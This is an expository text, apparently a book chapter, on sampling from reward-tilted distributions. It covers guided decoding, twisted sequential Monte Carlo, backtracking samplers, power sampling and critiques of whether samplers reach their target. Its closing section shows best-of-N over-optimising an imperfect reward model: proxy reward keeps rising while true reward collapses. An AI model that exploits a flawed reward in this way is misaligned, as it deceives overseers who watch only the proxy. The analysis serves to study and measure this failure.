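Copying promising unfinished responses helps only if the program can judge how promising each one is. For sampling from π*, the right measure is the prefix value V(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the unfinished response s. V equals Z for an empty response and exp(r/β) for a finished one.

### The exact next-token rule

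The target's probability of beginning with s is the sum of its probabilities for every response s + e, where e is an ending:

π*(s) = Σ π₀(s) × π₀(e | s) × exp(r(s + e)/β) / Z = π₀(s) × V(s) / Z

Dividing π*(s + t) by π*(s), where t is the next token, gives

π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) × V(s + t) / V(s)

These probabilities add up to one because V(s) is the average of V(s + t) over the reference model's next tokens. Given V, a program could therefore draw exact samples from the target one token at a time, without discarding any.

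Suppose a response begins with "Since" or "The", each with probability 1/2. After "Since", one completion in ten has a weight exp(r/β) of 11 and the rest have a weight of 1, so the average weight V is 2. After "The", every completion has a weight of 1, so V is 1. Under the target distribution, a response begins with "Since" with probability (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or 2/3.

Obvious shortcuts give the wrong odds. A typical completion has a weight of 1 after either word, so scoring only typical completions would leave the odds at 50:50. Generating one random completion after each word and choosing between the words in proportion to the completions' weights gives "Since" a probability of 54%. Averaging the rewards before exponentiating gives 56% at β = 1. All three methods underrate an opening whose value comes from a few excellent completions. Considering only the best completion after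 each word overrates it, giving 92%.

An exact V requires a sum over all completions, which is normally out of reach, so practical methods estimate it.

### Guided decoding

Yang and Klein introduced FUDGE in 2021 for hard filters, where V(s) is the probability that the finished text will pass. As *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes, the reference model completes many unfinished texts, and a classifier learns to predict from the unfinished part whether the finished text will pass. FUDGE then multiplies the next-token probabilities by the classifier's predictions and renormalises. Sampling this way would be exact if the classifier were perfect.

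*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a learned prefix scorer in two ways. The token-by-token version adjusts each next-token probability. When the scorer predicts average reward and the program exponentiates the prediction, this version is the 56% shortcut. The blockwise version draws several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. According to the paper, the blockwise version isn't designed to solve the KL-penalised objective optimally. Like best-of-N, it favours high scores more strongly as the number of candidates grows.

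Other methods use an ordinary reward model, trained only on complete responses. ARGS applies it directly to each partial response, where its scores can be badly wrong. Transfer-Q generates a 20-token continuation after each of ten candidate tokens and scores the results. This is close to the one-completion shortcut, except that the continuation often ends before the response is complete, so the reward model still scores a fragment.

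Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a reward model that is itself a language model, π_r. The reward of a response is its log-probability under π_r, so it splits into a sum of token-level rewards. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. At each step, the program samples from

π(t | s) ∝ π₀(t | s) × π_r(t | s)^(1/β)

Xu and colleagues prove that the log-probability form can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. However, the tilted distribution multiplies the two models' probabilities for whole responses and normalises once, whereas GenARM normalises at every token. Suppose that β = 1 and both models give "Since" and "The" equal probability. After "Since", both give the same next word a probability of 1. After "The", π₀ gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π_r gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products of the two models'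 next-word probabilities add up to 1 after "Since" but only 0.18 after "The", so the tilted distribution begins with "Since" 85% of the time. GenARM does so 50% of the time, because its probabilities for the first word don't depend on the later disagreement. Some other π_r would make the per-token rule exact, but training with the preference loss doesn't generally produce it.

GenARM still worked well in practice. On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge, it roughly tied with a DPO model, winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%. Against the same DPO model, ARGS won only 24% and Transfer-Q 31%. GenARM took 7 seconds to write 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 131 seconds. Both GenARM and DPO involved fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data, so GenARM saved no training here. Its advantage is that a small reward model can guide a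 much larger frozen model. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter π_r recovered more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that DPO achieved by tuning the large model. GenARM also beat best-of-16 at every model size.

Balancing several preferences with GenARM requires a separate reward model for each. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) train a single reward model that takes the desired weight of each preference as an input, and they sample with the same per-token rule. They measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's outputs match or beat. UniARM reached 129, compared with 98 for GenARM and 109 for PARM, an earlier single-model method. When the 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, UniARM reached 132, GenARM 112 and PARM 121. The models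 that scored these outputs also appear to have labelled the training pairs, so the gains may not carry over fully to human judges.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Guided decoding commits to each token as it goes, so a bad estimate of V directly distorts the output. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can correct such errors by growing K partial responses, called particles, side by side. Zhao and colleagues use a learned estimate ψ of the prefix value, which they call a twist function. Each round has three steps:

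1. Propose: extend each particle s with a token t drawn from a proposal distribution q(t | s).
2. Weight: give the extended particle the weight [π₀(t | s)/q(t | s)] × ψ(s + t)/ψ(s). At the last token, use the true exp(r/β) in place of ψ(s + t).
3. Resample: draw K particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

After the last token, the program picks one response with probability proportional to its final weight. In the earlier example with 1,000 particles, the reference model starts about 500 responses with "Since" and 500 with "The". Accurate twists give the two groups weights in a ratio of 2:1, and resampling leaves about 667 responses that start with "Since" and 333 that start with "The".

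Inaccurate twists waste particles, but the result still converges to the target as K grows, provided the twists are positive. Suppose the reference model is the proposal. When the weights along one response are multiplied, each ψ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel except the constant at the start, and the product is proportional to exp(r/β). If the program never resamples before the end, the method is soft best-of-N.

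The proposal can also use the twists, with q proportional to π₀(t | s) × ψ(s + t). This is guided decoding with the weights as a correction. If ψ equals V, all the weights are equal and resampling is unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues trained twists by a contrastive method, raising ψ on beginnings of approximate target samples and lowering it on beginnings that are likely under the current twists. They tested the twists on a tiny story-writing model, with a target restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such rare failures is useful for safety testing. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story, and weighting complete draws from the reference model generally found none. SMC with proposals from the reference model approached the target when K was large, but twisted proposals needed orders of magnitude fewer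 particles. With twisted proposals, resampling made no visible difference.

They also compared single draws from twisted proposals with models fine-tuned for the same target using PPO or distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(π* ‖ π). Each cell gives KL(output ‖ target), then KL(target ‖ output).

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
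| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |

Contrastive twists did best on reviews, while DPG was clearly better at filling in text, where exact target samples were available for training. The models were small and the texts short, so the results in the table are weak evidence about aligning a modern chatbot.

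The comparison depends on knowing ln Z, and Zhao and colleagues found a way to bracket it. An ordinary SMC run gives an estimate of ln Z that is too low on average. Including one exact target sample among the particles, and keeping it through every resampling step, gives an estimate that is too high on average. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between SMC's own output and the target. The exact sample provides information that SMC's own draws can't, but such samples are hard to get in the cases where people most need a better sampler.

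### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a set of particles worth fewer than its number suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_K)² / (w₁² + … + w_K²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals K, the number of particles, when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one particle dominates. Four particles holding responses A, B, C and D from the four-response model, at β = 1, have weights of 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Their ESS is 973/466, or 2.1. When K is large, the ESS is about K/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal. In the four-response model, that is 38% of K.

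Over a long response, the ESS collapses because the weights multiply. In the earlier example of independent two-token blocks, where one option has probability 5/8 under the proposal and 1/2 under the target, each block divides the ESS by about 1.067. After 50 blocks, 1,000 draws have an ESS of about 40, and after 100 blocks, fewer than 2.

Resampling makes the weights equal again, which restores the nominal ESS to K. But copies of a particle share the same beginning. After many rounds, all the particles may descend from a single one, and SMC cannot revise the opening they share. This is also a concern for Power-SMC, which uses particles to sample from a power distribution. A common compromise is to resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold such as K/2. Zhao and colleagues got similar results whether they used the ESS to decide when to resample or resampled at every step.

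A high ESS doesn't prove that the sample is good either. If the program samples ten completions of "Since", all ten have a weight of 1 about 35% of the time. The ESS is then 10, the maximum, even though the sample contains none of the completions that supply more than half of the target's probability after that word.

### How errors in prefix values compound

Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in the values can ruin guided decoding when responses are long. In one example, a reference model generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target allows only strings without c. The estimated values are correct except that they are too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. Guided decoding then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each step instead of 1/2.

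With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.524. Although no single estimate is off by more than 10%, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. Random variation in the number of a's grows with the square root of the length, but the bias grows in proportion to the length and eventually becomes much larger.

In another example, each estimate is one step late, so V̂(s + t) is the value of s. It is then the same for every next token t, so it provides no guidance and the output follows the reference model. The estimates contain useful information, but it arrives after the program has chosen the token.

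Twisted SMC can use some of this late information. In the example with three letters, when a particle has just added the letter a, its next weight is divided by an inflated ψ(s), so resampling partly undoes the bias. Rohatgi and colleagues instead let a single response backtrack.

### Backtracking

Their algorithm, VGB, treats unfinished responses as the nodes of a tree. Adding a token moves down to a child, and deleting the last token moves up to the parent. From a response s, the program stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves with probabilities proportional to

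- V̂(s) for deleting the last token
- π₀(t | s) × V̂(s + t) for adding token t

Apart from the pauses, the program differs from guided decoding only in that it can delete tokens. If an inflated estimate led it to add a token, the same estimate makes it more likely to delete that token on the next move.

This works because the program chooses among the links at each node in proportion to their strengths, where the link between s and s + t has strength π₀(s + t) × V̂(s + t). In the long run, such a walk visits each node in proportion to the total strength of its links. A finished response y has only one link, so if the program uses the true exp(r/β) there, it visits y in proportion to π₀(y) × exp(r/β). Finished responses therefore appear in exactly the target's proportions, however wrong the estimates are elsewhere in the tree.

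The estimates do affect how long this takes. If they are accurate, V̂(s) equals the sum of the weights for adding a token, so the program deletes tokens as often as it adds them. The text's length then follows an unbiased random walk, which takes about H² moves to first reach H tokens. For 100 tokens, that is about 10,000 moves, or about 20,000 steps including the pauses.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps bring the finished responses close to the target, where H is the response length and logarithmic factors are ignored. A run may stop at an unfinished response. Repeating runs until one ends at a finished response raises the total to around H³ steps, which a simple modification reduces to H². The number of steps is polynomial in the length, whereas rejection sampling on whole responses can need exponentially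 many draws.

A weaker theorem covers learned value functions that are accurate on average but far off for some prefixes, and it doesn't require the true final reward. Except for responses that together hold a share δ of the target's probability, VGB produces every response with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With H = 100, δ = 0.1 and even ε = 0, this factor is 1 in 48,000, and the number of steps grows as H⁵/δ⁴. The theorem shows that exponential failure is avoidable, but it isn't a practical guarantee.

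The experiments are more encouraging, though they cover only constraints that a program can check:

- With values trained on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the target than guided decoding, and its advantage grew with length.
- For strings of balanced brackets, no setting of blockwise best-of-N or blockwise rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even with as many calls to the language model.
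- For Python test cases written by a model with half a billion parameters, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70. It did no better on the types of object in the tests.
- For sentences without the letter "e", a GPT-4o-mini judge found VGB's output more coherent than that of a decoder that only blocks forbidden tokens.

These runs stopped at the first finished response to save time. This can bias the output, so the runs don't directly test the theorems. Most of the gains required extra computation. Backtracking also assumes that the program can delete what it has written, but an agent can't undo some of its actions.

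### Sampling by perturbing activations

A sampler can also search among a model's internal activations. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, add Gaussian noise to the pre-logits, the vector from which the model's last layer computes its token scores. In each round, their method, AISP, generates 32 responses, each with its own noise at every position, and always picks the most probable token after adding the noise. It then averages the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that led to higher rewards, and centres the next round of noise on this average. The weights also correct for the shift in the centre. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring of the 1,024 responses.

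The theory behind AISP uses a tilted distribution over noise vectors instead of text, with the noisy model as its reference. AISP returns the top response, so its output isn't a sample from the target distribution. In practice, AISP is an adaptive best-of-N, and with a single round and a temperature near zero it becomes ordinary best-of-N on noisy outputs.

AISP had a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 with ordinary sampling in all twelve combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. In the most favourable combination, the average rose from −2.38 to −1.39. Kanai and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 40%, but the percentage means little because the reward scale has an arbitrary zero. When GPT-4 compared the responses, AISP led in nine combinations, tied in two and trailed in one, often by small margins. So its more efficient search for reward led to only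 modest gains in judged quality. AISP also needs access to the model's internals, and its search rounds must run one after another.

### Particle methods for black-box agents

Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text. SMC can still work with them if the model itself makes the proposals, because its probabilities then cancel from the weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that carry out tasks over many steps, such as shopping on a website. Each particle is a whole history of actions and results. A smaller open model, with 8 or 11 billion parameters in the main tests, estimates how much reward is still to come. At chosen steps, the program copies histories with high estimates and drops others.

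Hwang and colleagues knowingly train this model to predict average future reward, although the exact weights require the average of the exponentiated reward. They report that this works well compared with the exact version, which takes more compute. The program then returns the history with the highest reward, so this output isn't a sample from the target either.

The table compares Agentic Monte Carlo with best-of-15 in three simulated environments. Both methods used 15 histories. Each cell gives the best-of-15 score, then the Agentic Monte Carlo score.

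| Environment | Small Llama model | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.562, 0.625 | 0.403, 0.488 | 0.519, 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 0.311, 0.347 | 0.616, 0.673 | 0.533, 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 0.296, 0.543 | 0.728, 0.852 | 0.889, 0.790 |

Agentic Monte Carlo did better in eight of the nine cases. On TextCraft with GPT-5.1, it scored a tenth of a point lower. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so that it dropped some histories that would have succeeded. Best-of-15 avoids this problem because it lets every run finish. Prompting a model to rate each history, without training it to do so, was also unreliable. It beat best-of-15 in some cases and did worse in others.

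In SciWorld, Agentic Monte Carlo also scored higher than a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with GRPO when it used 25 histories from the same model without fine-tuning. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it needed only five histories to beat a GRPO-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, though much of that lead may come from the stronger agent. The GRPO scores came from another paper, and Agentic Monte Carlo chose its final answer using the environment's score, which an agent outside a simulator may not have.

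## Whether samplers reach their target: the case of power sampling

Metropolis-Hastings and sequential Monte Carlo come with proofs that their output approaches the target distribution as the number of steps or particles grows. Real runs use limited numbers, and a good benchmark score doesn't show that the output is close to the target. If a sampler returns response y with probability q(y), its divergence from the target is

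KL(q ‖ π*) = ln Z + the average, over the sampler's outputs, of [ln q(y) − ln π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

Z usually can't be computed, and neither can q(y), which requires a sum over every series of proposals or resampling steps that could have ended in y. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that we can draw samples from a Metropolis-Hastings chain but can't compute the probability that it returns a given text. The paper instead sorts texts into ten bins and compares the share that each distribution puts in each bin. Merging texts into bins can lower a KL divergence but can't raise it, so this test can reveal a large error but can't rule one out.

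*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) compares samplers by ln Z − KL, which it estimates from below. Z depends only on the target, so if one sampler's true value is 3 higher than another's, its KL divergence is 3 lower. But the comparison can't distinguish divergences of 0.1 and 3.1 from divergences of 100 and 103. Zhao and colleagues' two-sided bounds on ln Z would help, but they require an exact sample from the target.

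Power sampling is the best-studied test of whether samplers reach their targets. It uses no preference reward, so it isn't itself an alignment method. But its target depends only on the reference model and one number, and several groups have built samplers for it and tested them on the same small models. One group has also trained a model towards the same target, which provides a check that most samplers lack.

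### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of each whole response to a power α above 1 and renormalises:

π_α(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^α / Σ π₀(y′ | x)^α

At α = 4, the usual choice, a response that is twice as likely as another under the reference model becomes 16 times as likely.

Decoding at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so separately at each token. Suppose a model has three possible replies: "Thank you" with probability 0.4, and "No problem" and "No worries" with probability 0.3 each. At α = 4, low-temperature decoding gives "Thank" a weight of 0.4⁴ and "No" a weight of 0.6⁴, so only 16% of its replies begin with "Thank". The power distribution weights complete replies, which gives "Thank" 0.4⁴ and "No" 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so 61% of its replies begin with "Thank". Low-temperature decoding favours "No" because the two replies that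 begin with it have a combined probability of 0.6, although each is less likely than "Thank you".

The power distribution is also a tilted distribution. Since π₀^α equals π₀ × exp((α − 1) × ln π₀), its reward is the response's log-probability, ln π₀(y), and β = 1/(α − 1), which is 1/3 at α = 4.

This reward contains no information about what people want. In the four-response model, setting α = 2 raises the probability of the rambling response A from 0.50 to 0.68 and lowers that of D, the best response, from 0.05 to 0.007. Power sampling can help only when the model's more probable responses also tend to be better. Researchers have mostly tried it on mathematics, code and science questions, where this is often true. Some of them argue that reinforcement learning on such tasks mainly concentrates probability on solutions the model was already likely to produce. If so, sampling from a sharper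 distribution might do as well.

### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du tested this idea in 2025 with a Metropolis-Hastings chain that builds up the response in blocks of 192 tokens. For each block, the program does the following:

1. Extend the current text by one block, using low-temperature decoding.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at low temperature.
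3. Accept or reject the new version with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, using the power distribution over texts of the current length as the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten proposals, then go on to the next block.

Working in blocks gives each chain a reasonable starting point. Later proposals can still rewrite earlier blocks.

Karan and Du compared the sampler with models that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems, and with a version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, that they trained by GRPO themselves. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

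| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct draw | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, direct draw | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
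| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 for both Qwen models tested, and beat it on HumanEval for all three models. This is impressive for a method that uses no training or reward, but low-temperature decoding alone accounts for 13 of the 20.8 points gained on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. The largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, is due as much to GRPO lowering Phi's score as to power sampling raising it. Gains were small on AlpacaEval, the only one of these benchmarks that measures general helpfulness.

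Accuracy improved with more proposals per block up to about ten, then stayed roughly level. That doesn't establish convergence, because accuracy would also level off if the chain were stuck.

### Faster samplers and better mixing

The exact next-token rule for the power distribution is

π_α(t | s) ∝ π₀(t | s)^α × ζ(s + t)

where ζ(s + t) is the average of π₀(e | s + t)^(α−1) over the reference model's possible endings e. This is the prefix-value rule for a log-probability reward. In the three-reply example, ζ is 1 after "Thank" and 0.5³, or 0.125, after "No", which corrects the low-temperature odds.

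*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates ζ by generating eight continuations for each of eight candidates. It uses the jackknife, a statistical correction, to reduce the bias from taking ratios of noisy averages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler scored 70.8 on MATH500, about the same as Karan and Du's chain, and 75.6 on HumanEval, 13 points higher than the chain. In the most favourable case, the sampler took 0.22 minutes per prompt and the chain took 2.5; in the least favourable, the sampler took 0.25 and the chain 0.63.

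Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use 64 particles instead. They extend each particle by low-temperature decoding and multiply its weight by Σ π₀(v | s)^α, summed over all possible next tokens v, which is large when the model is confident about the next token. They prove that, among proposals based only on the text so far, low-temperature decoding makes the weights vary least at each step. In the three-reply example, about 11 of the 64 particles begin with "Thank" and 53 with "No". The next step multiplies the weights of the "No" particles by 0.125 and leaves the others unchanged, which restores the 61% share for "Thank". This correction comes one token late, so it works only if enough "Thank" particles remain.

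Power-SMC scored 71.5 on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, and the Markov chain scored 70.6. Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long as a direct draw, while the chain took 28.3 times as long. Azizi and colleagues also got a score of 64.0 on HumanEval with direct draws, which is nearly twice the score Karan and Du got with direct draws from the same model and higher than the score Karan and Du got with power sampling. Gains on that benchmark evidently depend a lot on how the test is run.

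Other work keeps Metropolis-Hastings but tries to make the chain mix faster. Zhou and colleagues cut responses where the model's uncertainty jumps. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 71.9 on MATH500, compared with 67.4 for cuts at random positions. They also compared their chain with best-of-N, which used at least as many tokens and selected the response with the highest average log-probability per token. The chain scored higher in all six settings when best-of-N used ordinary draws, and in five of six when it used low-temperature draws.

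Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains at once, each with a different α. The chains with a small α move around more freely, and neighbouring chains sometimes swap their current responses. If two neighbours have powers α₁ < α₂ and responses y₁ and y₂, they swap with probability

min(1, exp((α₂ − α₁) × (ln π₀(y₁) − ln π₀(y₂))))

In parallel tempering, chains that target different powers of the model's distribution can swap responses. With powers of 2 and 4, the chains always swap if the flatter chain, with power 2, has the more probable response. If its response is less probable by 2 units of log-probability, they swap about 2% of the time. The swaps keep every chain's target unchanged and need no extra calls to the model.

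On Qwen3-8B, parallel tempering reached 88.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 82.2% for Karan and Du's chain and 83.9% for a direct draw. A single chain generating the same number of tokens reached 85.6%, and the same number of chains without swaps reached 86.0%. The swaps therefore seem to help, though some of the other differences are tiny. On two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the swaps raised accuracy from 76.7% to 78.3%, or one problem in 60.

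### An error in the original chain

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found that once a response has ended, Karan and Du's program can shorten it but never lengthen it, because the program generates new endings only up to the response's current length. The exact Metropolis-Hastings rule would reject a shorter proposal because the reverse move is impossible, but the program can accept it.

Their example has two tokens, "a" and an end marker "e", each with probability 1/2, and a maximum length of two tokens. At α = 2, the target gives the reply "e" a probability of 2/3, and "ae" and "aa" 1/6 each. The faulty chain eventually gets stuck at a length of one token, where it alternates between "e" and an unfinished "a". Its total variation distance from the target therefore approaches 1/2 rather than 0. Allowing every proposal to run to the maximum length fixes this, and the distance then falls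 to 5/8 of its previous value with every step.

### The critique by Talwar and colleagues

Two exact samplers for the same distribution must have the same expected accuracy. The large differences between samplers on the same model therefore suggest that most of them haven't reached the target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that no existing sampler reaches it at realistic budgets, and that the samplers' gains come from searching for probable text.

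One test of Metropolis-Hastings ran chains for 400 steps and compared them with a hill-climber, a program that ignores the correction for proposals and mostly moves to more probable responses. As the exponent α rose to 4, the chains behaved increasingly like the hill-climber and stayed in one high-probability region.

This part of the argument is less conclusive than it looks, because a correct chain would also stay put if the target had nearly all its probability in that region. The explanation also depends on the proposals. When they come from decoding at temperature 1/α, as in Karan and Du's reasoning experiments, the π₀(y)^α terms cancel from the acceptance ratio. The ratio is then the product of the sums Σ π₀(v | s)^α along the new ending, divided by the same product along the old one. These products can differ enormously, so the chain may still act almost greedily, but it then moves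 towards text in which the model is confident at each step.

Talwar and colleagues object to Scalable Power Sampling because the probabilities of long continuations, raised to the power α − 1, differ by hundreds of units on a log scale. The estimate of ζ then depends almost entirely on the most probable sampled continuation, so the method amounts to choosing the candidate whose sampled continuations include the most probable one.

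The evidence against Power-SMC is stronger. At α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end of the run, the 64 particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. On one MATH500 problem, the log-probabilities of the outputs hardly changed when α rose from 1.5 to 4, although the target changes a lot over that range. Azizi and colleagues report that about 14 of the 64 particles typically leave descendants after a resampling step. To slow this collapse, they raise α gradually over the first 100 tokens, which improved accuracy by about two points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

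Talwar and colleagues then replaced the weights with a cruder rule. Their program decodes 16 responses at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable and copies them to bring the total back to 16. They also trained a model directly towards the power distribution. Each table cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then GPQA.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
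| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature | 63.1, 31.4 | 75.4, 35.1 | 41.7, 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6, 31.9 | 76.9, 35.8 | 46.6, 28.0 |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2, 32.2 | 77.0, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0, 29.7 | 76.9, 32.6 | 45.6, 26.5 |
| Model trained towards the target | collapsed | 78.4, 41.0 | 43.6, 29.2 |

The crude rule comes within one point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for every model, but on GPQA it does worse than Power-SMC and even low-temperature decoding for all three. Ordinary best-of-N slightly beats Power-SMC on GPQA but trails it by about three points on MATH500 for two of the models. Azizi and colleagues also found that best-of-N trails on MATH500, with 67.0 for best-of-64 and 71.5 for Power-SMC.

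Copying promising partial responses helps in mathematics, and the comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a well-designed chain also beats simple selection. But a method can search better than best-of-N without sampling accurately from the power distribution, and no result here shows that any sampler has reached that distribution on real text.

### Whether the target is a good one

The trained model is a test of the target itself. Because the power distribution is a tilted distribution, Talwar and colleagues could train towards it with standard reinforcement learning methods. They started from low-temperature decoding, so training only had to supply the correction for future tokens, and raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4. Because this model's probabilities are easy to compute, they could also track KL(π ‖ π_α) − ln Z during training.

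That quantity shows whether the model is getting closer to the target, but without Z it doesn't show how close the model is. They also can't compute the quantity for Power-SMC. Their claim that the trained model is far more faithful rests partly on how the log-probabilities of its outputs responded to α, which is reasonable evidence but doesn't measure the distance to the target.

The trained model did best on both benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored three points lower than Power-SMC on MATH500. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it collapsed into very short answers, so there is no score.

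One would expect this collapse from the target distribution. Suppose a model ends its response immediately once in 1,000 draws and otherwise writes one of a huge number of equally likely solutions, each 300 tokens long with a probability of 0.9 per token. At α = 4, the empty response has a weight of 0.001⁴, or 10⁻¹², while all the solutions together have a weight of about 0.9⁹⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁴². The power distribution therefore almost always gives the empty response. A sampler with 64 low-temperature particles would almost never draw that response, so it would keep producing solutions.

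Power-SMC's score of 70.6 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base probably depended on its failure to reach its target. Instruction tuning makes premature endings much rarer, which may be why the target worked better for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, identify another weakness, which is that a single α can be too weak for some problems and far too strong for others. When α is close to 1, the KL divergence between the power distribution and the reference model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of ln π₀(y). If the standard deviation of the log-probabilities is 2 on one problem and 20 on another, the same small increase in α moves the second distribution 100 times as far in KL divergence. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, replacing ordinary draws with power samples made majority votes less accurate, by up to 18.5 points. Yang, Sun and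 Ma propose reweighting responses by their rank within each problem, with a limit on the advantage of the top-ranked responses.

### What carries over to preference rewards

The collapse of the particles doesn't carry over directly to reward-tilted targets, because their weights can vary far less between responses. In the four-response model at β = 1, the best response has a weight exp(r/β) about 20 times that of the worst. Under the power distribution at α = 4, two long responses whose log-probabilities differ by 30 have weights that differ by a factor of exp(90). Sampling is therefore much easier when a reward model's scores stay within a few units, unless β is very small or the reward adds up over tokens, as in GenARM.

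QAlign also mixes slowly, since it rarely changes early decisions. Parallel tempering should work for QAlign too, with a ladder of β values in place of α. QAlign doesn't share the shortening error, since the reference model always generates the new ending to completion.

Talwar and colleagues' checks would also be useful for preference rewards. A developer can lower β and see whether the output changes as the target does, count how many distinct beginnings survive among the particles, and compare the sampler with a simple selection rule that uses the same amount of compute. If the simple rule does equally well on the benchmark, the sampler's score is not evidence that it is close to π*.

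The bias toward very short answers comes from using log-probability as the reward, and a reward learned from preferences need not share it. But a reward model may give high scores to other bad responses that the reference model rarely produces. A small pool of samples or a short Markov chain will often miss these responses, so good results with little compute don't guarantee that sampling from the exact target is safe.

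## Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward model

The four-response model shows how an overrated response can do harm even if the reference model rarely produces it. Suppose D, the full sentence with the dates in office, gives the wrong dates. Its proxy reward is still 3, but its true reward is 0. The two rewards are equal for each of A, B and C.

| Method | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
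| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Best-of-6 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.96 | 0.08 |
| Exact sampling, β = 1 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Exact sampling, β = 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| Exact sampling, β = 0.25 | 2.94 | 0.11 |

The true reward of best-of-N peaks at N = 6, and from N = 24 on it is lower than that of a single draw. The proxy reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would think that best-of-N was still improving.

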